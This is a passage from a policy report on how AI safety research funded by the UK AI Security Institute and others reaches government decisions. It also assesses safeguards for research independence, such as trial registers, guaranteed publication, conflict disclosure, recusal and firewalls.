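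Grant-funded work may also have influenced policy without any document recording it. UK AISI's sponsors speak to their teams about once a month. If several teams reported that a popular safety method kept failing, the sponsors would probably become more pessimistic about it, and UK AISI might give ministers more pessimistic advice. This would be conceptual use, and an outsider could discover it only by asking the officials.

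Staff who hold two posts make such influence more likely and harder to trace. Jade Leung, now vice-chair of UK AISI, is also security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced in September. Leung could pass a grant-holder's finding from one body to the other in conversation.

The International AI Safety Report is a different kind of outside work, and its delivery is at least documented. Independent experts reviewed the evidence for the report, and UK AISI provided the secretariat. In January 2025, shortly before publication, Kyle (2025), then the minister responsible, sent the final text to the chair of the Commons science committee. His letter proves that the report reached Parliament, but showing that it was useful there would require comparing the committee's questions and recommendations from before and after it read the report.

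### What the November 2026 letter did

On 29 November 2026, UK AISI sent Burnham a letter that he used the next day to announce a change in the government's approach. This is the clearest recent example of AI evidence reaching the top of the British government, but the evidence came from an institute inside government rather than from independent researchers.

Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), the institute's directors, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. In the passages Burnham read out, they wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They stressed that they were highly uncertain, but believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls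 for global action* (2026) quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

Some of the evidence came from the companies. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the letter included OpenAI's estimate that its AI research agents' usage in September was worth roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. UK AISI may have had no better source, since only OpenAI knows how it uses its agents. But outside researchers cannot easily check the figure, and a company that tells investors its AI is improving fast has some reason to choose a high estimate.

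Burnham described the letter as one of several reasons for speaking out. The Prime Minister also credited conversations with AI companies and other national leaders, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before the letter's date. He also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Department for Work and Pensions had just suffered an attack in which AI may have played a part.

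The dates make it unlikely that the letter alone changed the policy:

- **September.** Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. More than 70 members of Parliament asked for a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.
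- **18 November.** The Commons business committee published its report on AI safety.
- **29 November.** UK AISI's directors dated their letter, and Burnham received it.
- **30 November.** Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement. His office published its press release, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), at 3.14 pm. The letter, listed as correspondence from the AI Security Institute (2026), followed ten minutes later.

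Governments rarely draft four principles for the G20 in a day, and Burnham said he had taken considerable advice beforehand. UK AISI had probably given some of that advice, in which case the letter summed up evidence that had already changed how Burnham saw the problem. The letter could also, or instead, have served as public support for an announcement he had already decided to make. Outsiders could tell more if the government disclosed who asked for the letter, when they asked, and what UK AISI had advised before then.

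It is also hard to judge how independent the letter was. UK AISI is part of the government and answers to ministers, and the Prime Minister's office published the letter. But the directors admitted that nobody had a reliable solution, which is awkward for a government that wants people to adopt AI quickly. An alarming assessment may also help the institute defend its budget. The letter cannot have caused the latest increase, because the Budget had already set aside £500 million for purposes that included AI testing and cyber defence, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

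The practical effects so far are modest. Burnham will chair a cabinet committee on AI, and UK AISI will draft standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. Other countries have not yet consented to the government's proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that ministers want international agreement before they introduce a dedicated AI law at home. The government's description of the problem has changed more than its legal powers have, which fits conceptual use better than instrumental use.

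The standards could be a better test of uptake than the letter. If UK AISI lists its sources, anyone can check whether they include work by grant-holders. If it also publishes drafts, outsiders could see whether that work changed the text or only supported it.

### What the Commons committee's report implies

In *Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that research and academic institutions should inform decisions about which risks society accepts, but that the decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". UK AISI sits between researchers and ministers as an adviser with no regulatory powers.

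The committee noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". Commissioned research is most likely to stall when this happens. If a grant-holder showed that a model's safeguards fail and the developer disagreed, UK AISI could repeat the test and publish the result, but no public body would have to decide who was right.

Several of the committee's ten gaps concern this missing step, including the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, safety evidence before release, and power to restrict or halt a model's use. A regulator with these powers would have a continuing need for AI safety research, much as NICE does for drug appraisals. It would be better to keep that regulator separate from UK AISI, because an institute that funded a study, repeated its tests and then enforced a rule based on it would be judging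 its own work at every stage.

Research on discrimination is even less certain to reach policy. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but no single body coordinates them. A team that found bias in an AI hiring tool might therefore have several regulators to report it to, none of them clearly responsible for acting.

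The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal response to *Guardrails for growth* is due around the middle of January 2027. Burnham's four principles partly overlap with the report's. They are human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and keeping the benefits of AI while limiting misuse. Byrne, who chairs the committee, told Burnham that they echoed many of the principles in its report.

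Burnham could echo the report without having been influenced by it, because he and the committee had heard from some of the same people. At the inquiry's first hearing in October, the committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI companies, and then UK AISI and senior officials, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026). Burnham had also been talking to UK AISI and the companies.

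"Independent" also has a narrow meaning in these proposals. Burnham wants experts who are independent of AI developers to check how the developers manage risks, possibly while working inside the companies. An academic with a UK AISI grant might qualify despite not being independent of the government. Working inside a company also would not guarantee a right to publish. Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's work on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that the principles drew on his conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, but he did not address the redactions.

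### Whether closeness to government costs independence

UK AISI sent its November letter directly to the Prime Minister, who quoted its conclusions to Parliament within a day. UK AISI's grant-holders, who are further from government, were not mentioned. This contrast seems to support the view that researchers gain influence by giving up independence, but the comparison is unfair because UK AISI's staff have had three years to produce evidence and most of the grant-holders have had less than one.

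Members of both Houses of Parliament have raised concerns about such closeness. In February 2024, the House of Lords report *Large language models and generative AI* called for stronger governance and transparency in the AI institute and its parent department, to guard against capture. In September 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, raised a similar concern about ARIA, a public research funder and Alignment Project partner. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had advised the Prime Minister on AI and was taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while intending to stay at ARIA. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. The letter does not allege that any had. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes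 UK AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

In two other cases, independence made research more useful because the decision-maker expected a powerful company or industry to challenge it. NICE routinely uses academic critiques whose content it does not control. The reanalysis of the Six Cities study helped the EPA defend its limits on fine particles partly because neither the agency nor industry had chosen the analysts.

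Working closely with a government does not guarantee that the government will act on the research either. The Sheffield team agreed to time its alcohol study to the government's decision, but the government still chose the weaker measure.

Officials may also value research that disagrees with them. For *Truth Tests and Utility Tests* (1980), Weiss and Michael Bucuvalas asked 155 decision-makers in mental health to rate summaries of real studies. They rated studies as more useful when the research was good and when it challenged existing policy. However, they were only giving opinions on summaries, with no budget or election at stake, and they found results more believable when the results matched their expectations. Still, the study gives researchers a reason not to assume that officials will ignore an awkward finding.

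In the cases that combined independence with uptake, officials helped choose the question and the timing, then had to deal with whatever answer the researchers gave. Where officials also tried to influence the answer, as at the Dutch justice ministry, the research was less independent, with no clear gain in uptake. This comparison rests on a few cases from different fields, and NICE's drug appraisals may be taken up mainly because each one ends in a decision.

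UK AISI could test the idea within its own grant schemes. It could randomly choose half of its finished projects and, for each, name an official who must publish a reply within three months explaining what the government will do about the findings and why. An assessor could compare the two halves a year later, counting policy uses of the research and requests to change or delay it. With about 30 projects in each half, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, such as a rise in policy use from 20% to 55%. If the replies made officials more anxious to control the findings, those requests might reveal it sooner.

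## Tests and audits of safeguards

Funders usually adopt safeguards because they sound sensible, and few have checked whether they work. Some evidence comes from laboratory experiments, comparisons of medical trials and an audit of European agencies. Each safeguard covers only some of the five channels of influence, so a sponsor may still be able to steer the research through another channel even if the fund follows one rule perfectly.

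### Public registers of studies

A register lists studies before anyone knows their results. It mainly protects publication, because outsiders can see when a listed study was never published, as in the electricity grid example. If the register also records what the team plans to measure, it protects the conduct of the study too, because a team that finds no effect on its chosen measure can't report a different one without outsiders being able to tell.

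Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the NIH. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). All the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials and named a main outcome before they published.

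In 12 of the later trials, some other measure of heart health improved significantly. Without registration, those teams might have presented that measure as their main result, and the share of positive trials would have stayed close to its earlier level.

AI researchers face the same temptation to report only favorable results. Suppose a team tests whether a safeguard reduces harmful answers in ten separate subject areas, and the safeguard does nothing. If each comparison has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a significant improvement, there is a 22% chance that at least one will. A team that had not named its main measure in advance could report only the area that appeared to improve.

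Registration may not have caused the fall in positive trials, because other things changed at about the same time. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some of these changes. For example, a benefit is harder to show when a treatment is compared with an existing drug instead of a placebo, but the later trials were no more likely to make that comparison. Two other changes are harder to rule out. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. NHLBI had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Since every later team registered and no earlier team did, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of these changes, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

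According to Kaplan and Irvin's list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so the teams had probably designed them before the new rules took hold. If registration made a difference, it was therefore probably by limiting which results the teams could report as their main finding.

The EU has a stricter rule for food safety. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), in force since 2021, requires a company to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of a study meant to support an application before the study begins. Laboratories in the EU must also notify EFSA of the study, according to EFSA slides. A company that wanted to hide an unwelcome study would therefore need the laboratory's help.

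EFSA (2024) counted 26,473 studies notified between March 2021 and November 2024. NutraIngredients' *Novel Foods* (2023) reports that EFSA had ended more than half of the novel food applications submitted since 2021 because they did not comply with the reform. Most of the noncompliance came from confusion over which tests companies had to notify, and EFSA later clarified its guidance. NutraIngredients' *EFSA puts F&B at ‘competitive disadvantage’* (2025) reports that industry groups still want changes to the reform to keep Europe competitive. In March, EFSA (2026) still listed compliance with the notification rule among the checks on health claims.

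These figures show that a regulator can make companies register their studies, but not whether the studies have become less favourable to the companies' products. The rule covers only studies meant to support an application, so it may reveal little about a product that a company drops after a bad result.

UK AISI's list of 60 alignment awards is a much weaker register because it does not commit the teams to particular tests. A better register would record the model version, the test and the main measure before the first run, and let teams add dated changes when a new model makes the plan obsolete. UK AISI could also copy the EU's double notification by having both the team and any developer that supplies a model report the study.

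### Guaranteed publication

A register can show that a result is missing, but making the result available requires a duty to publish. Medicine's experience suggests that such a duty needs enforcement. The American trial registry added a results database in 2007. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that only 36% of completed trials from that year posted results, compared with 9% to 25% in earlier years.

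The median time to report also fell, from 29 months for trials that began in 2007 to 10 months for those that began in 2020. The true improvement is probably smaller, because slow trials from 2020 had not yet reported.

UK AISI required publication under its Systemic Safety Grants but not under the Alignment Project. Two AI companies have recently announced terms for outside evaluators who work inside them. The companies are hosts rather than government funders, but they have similar reasons to want control over what is published.

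In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope of work, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

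Both arrangements are better for readers than a secret veto, because a report with gaps at least shows that someone did the work. How much better depends on the details:

- **Redactions.** Anthropic's right is narrow by its own description. OpenAI's covers confidential information, so it matters who decides what is confidential and whether a test result can count. Anthropic's redactions have already drawn the complaint from Byrne described earlier. Evaluators could answer such complaints by stating whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusion.
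- **Delays.** A request that the evaluator can refuse is much weaker than the approval clause Kypri was offered. But even a few months' delay could mean that a report appears after the company has replaced the model.
- **Scope.** Evaluators can publish only what they study, and the agreed scope may leave out the awkward question.

On paper, Anthropic has promised METR more than UK AISI promises the Alignment Project's grant-holders in its general guidance, which does not rule out a veto. Individual grant agreements may be firmer. An AI institute could rule out a veto, as Anthropic has, and set a maximum delay.

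### Disclosure of conflicts

Disclosure leaves the funder's influence in place and relies on readers to adjust for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can also make advice more biased.

Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail. The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars of coins closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimate was too high. In half of the groups where the adviser benefited from high estimates, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money.

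The jars held $18.16 on average.

| What earned the adviser money | Average advice | Average estimate | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure raised the average advice by $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than those who did not. Their average estimate happened to be almost exactly right because people tended to undervalue the jars and the inflated advice offset this, but individual estimates were further off.

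Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may have felt less guilty about exaggerating once they had warned the estimator. They may also have exaggerated more because they expected the estimator to discount what they said.

Cain then ran a similar experiment with 261 people and local house prices, which participants could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict of interest suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,000.

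Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Sah directly replicated the house-price experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest. Disclosure had little or no effect on how people used the advice in the new data, but the combined original and new results showed that the people advised earned less with disclosure. *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) used a different experiment and found that deceptive advice was equally common with and without disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

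Some of the disagreement may arise because lies are easier to detect in some experiments than in others. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that experiments favourable to disclosure often make an adviser's lie unrealistically obvious to the audience. Most real bias is unintentional and harder to spot. An AI researcher who chooses an easy test, for example, may sincerely think it is the right one. Cain has a stake in this argument as an author of the original study, but the distinction between obvious lies and unintentional bias is plausible.

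Disclosure works better when people can refuse the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, had advisers help others estimate the number of dots in a grid. When advisers could not avoid the conflict, disclosure made their advice worse, as in the coin experiment. When they could refuse it, 63% accepted it if it would stay hidden, but only 33% did if they had to disclose it. The people they advised were right 35% of the time when disclosure was required, compared with 14% when the conflict stayed hidden.

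A university researcher can often refuse a company's consulting fee, so a disclosure rule may deter some from taking it. The rule will do less to prevent a conflict that comes with the work, such as needing a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Also, the advisers in the experiments gave a number without supporting evidence. Published methods and data leave a researcher less room to exaggerate, so the risk of exaggeration is probably greater when a funded expert gives ministers an opinion in a meeting.

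UK AISI names the Alignment Project's co-funders, which lets readers allow for their interests, but it is less thorough about its advisers' company ties.

### Recusal and bans

Recusal keeps a person with a conflict of interest out of a particular decision, while a ban keeps them out of the post. Both can protect the choice of research questions and researchers if someone identifies the conflict in time.

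In *Management of conflict of interest in selected EU agencies* (2012), the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined the agencies for aviation safety, chemicals, food safety and medicines. It concluded that none of the four managed conflicts of interest adequately. The aviation agency had no policy of its own and did not collect declarations of interest from its staff, board or experts. The court's recommendations included screening candidates before appointment and assessing declarations by clear and objective criteria.

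The food and medicines agencies had the most advanced policies, but good rules alone were evidently not enough to reassure politicians. The European Parliament had postponed approval of both agencies' accounts for 2010, partly over conflicts of interest.

Some of the conflicts came from the agencies' structure, and recusal handles such conflicts poorly. National authorities supplied most members of the medicines agency's board, and the board set the fees that the agency paid those authorities for scientific work. If everyone with an interest had withdrawn, few people would have been left to decide. An AI institute that relies on developers for access to models has a similar problem, because an official's recusal doesn't remove that dependence.

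The auditors examined policies and procedures in place up to October 2011. They did not test whether conflicts had changed any scientific opinion, so the audit shows weak protection but not how much harm resulted. In its response, the European Medicines Agency described an "expert witness" role in which people with serious conflicts may only provide information and answer questions. It also published experts' declarations with a risk level for each. An AI fund could use the same role for an adviser whose organisation had applied for money.

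### The Clifford case

A British case in 2026 tested whether recusal could satisfy the public. As mentioned earlier, Matt Clifford planned to stay on as chair of ARIA while working for Anthropic. The new job was to manage the company's relations with governments outside North America. McDonald (2026), the science minister, gave the main dates in a letter to the Commons science committee:

- **31 July.** Officials learned of Clifford's plan to join Anthropic.
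- **August.** They agreed that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage.
- **2 September.** The appointment became public.
- **4 September.** Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, objected to the arrangement.
- **6 September.** Clifford decided to resign, and later agreed to stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor.

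Clifford presented the resignation as a personal decision to avoid distracting from ARIA's work. Stan (2026) writes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that, according to the Guardian, senior members of Parliament had forced it. Times Higher Education reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) that Onwurah still thought there were questions to answer.

The recusals may have protected ARIA's actual independence. McDonald's letter describes an assessment under the government's code of conduct and mentions no misuse of information. But the recusals did not protect ARIA's perceived independence, because a committee chair objected within a week of the appointment becoming public. This is one case, and a chair's objections do not show what most people thought. Still, the recusals did not secure the confidence of Parliament, which a public research funder needs.

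Outsiders cannot see whether a recusal works. They would have had to trust Clifford to keep two jobs separate, which was what was in doubt. Recusal also works better for occasional conflicts, such as when a panel member's colleague applies for a grant. A chair influences the direction of the whole organisation, and much of ARIA's research involves AI. In a letter published by the House of Commons committee, Onwurah asked whether the government considered any conflict too serious for recusal. McDonald replied without giving a threshold.

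The government set stricter terms for the two months before Clifford left. They barred ARIA and Anthropic from agreeing any partnership, required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight on how it was using the safeguards, and excluded Clifford from decisions on the wider AI sector that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic. If a short transition needed these terms, it is hard to see why the August arrangement, as McDonald described it, would have been enough permanently.

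Two days after the resignation became public, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model for British testing. Nothing suggests that Clifford was involved in that decision. But for a time Clifford chaired one British public body while being responsible for relations between the government and Anthropic, which had refused a request from another public body.

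An AI institute could avoid a similar dispute by deciding in advance which posts people cannot hold while working for an AI company, as the EU has done for its scientific panel. It could also publish the terms of any recusal when it announces an appointment. Outsiders can check a ban more easily than a recusal, but a ban can exclude the people who know most, as the EPA's bar on grant-holders threatened to do.

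### Firewalls and independent review

A single firewall can protect the choice of researcher, the conduct of a study and its publication. The best evidence for firewalls is the record of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), where one committee chooses studies and another reviews them. That record cannot show how the same research would have turned out without the firewall.

Kaplan and Irvin's data offer a little more evidence about pooled money. At least 23 of the 25 later heart trials had some industry sponsorship or donated drugs, but only two of the 25 found a benefit. In the study of highly cited trials described earlier, 80% of those with mixed funding favoured the sponsor. Public control and registration may explain part of the difference. But successful trials are also more likely to be highly cited, and NHLBI may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain. At most two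 of the later heart trials had no industry support, so the data barely allow a comparison between trials with and without it.

Independent review protects research by letting someone outside the project look for its weaknesses. NICE's academic critics can find errors in a company's model because they have the model, whereas HEI's reviewers missed the software fault in the study of American cities. The EU's food reform allows a stronger check, since the European Commission can ask EFSA to commission further studies when it doubts the evidence.

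UK AISI could set aside money to repeat a random sample of the studies it funds, using teams that neither it nor the developers had chosen. Suppose 12 of 60 studies had a serious flaw that a repeat would reveal. Repeating six would give a 75% chance of finding at least one. Knowing that any study might be repeated could also discourage teams from running weak tests.

### How the safeguards compare

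| Safeguard | Channels it can protect | Evidence | Use in AI programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | Publication, and conduct if it records the planned measures | Positive heart trials fell from 57% to 8%, but other changes may explain this | UK AISI lists its alignment awards without committing teams to particular tests |
| Guaranteed publication | Publication | More medical trials post results, but many still do not | A duty in the Systemic Safety Grants, case-by-case limits in the Alignment Project, and no veto for Anthropic over METR |
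| Disclosure | None directly, though it may deter people from accepting a conflict | Experiments disagree, and some found more biased advice | UK AISI names its co-funders but not all its advisers' company ties |
| Recusal | Choice of question and researcher | Auditors found weak conflict rules at four EU agencies, and recusal did not satisfy critics in the Clifford case | The Alignment Project considers conflicts, but its guidance does not say when people must withdraw |
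| Ban | Choice of question and researcher | Case histories only, with a risk of losing expertise | The EU's scientific panel excludes people with ties to AI providers |
| Firewall | Choice of researcher, conduct and publication | HEI's record, without a controlled comparison | The Alignment Project's guidance lets funders score full applications |
| Independent review | Conduct | Academic critics found plain errors in about a third of the drug models they reanalysed | Outsiders assessed applications for the Systemic Safety Grants, and evaluators now work inside some AI companies |
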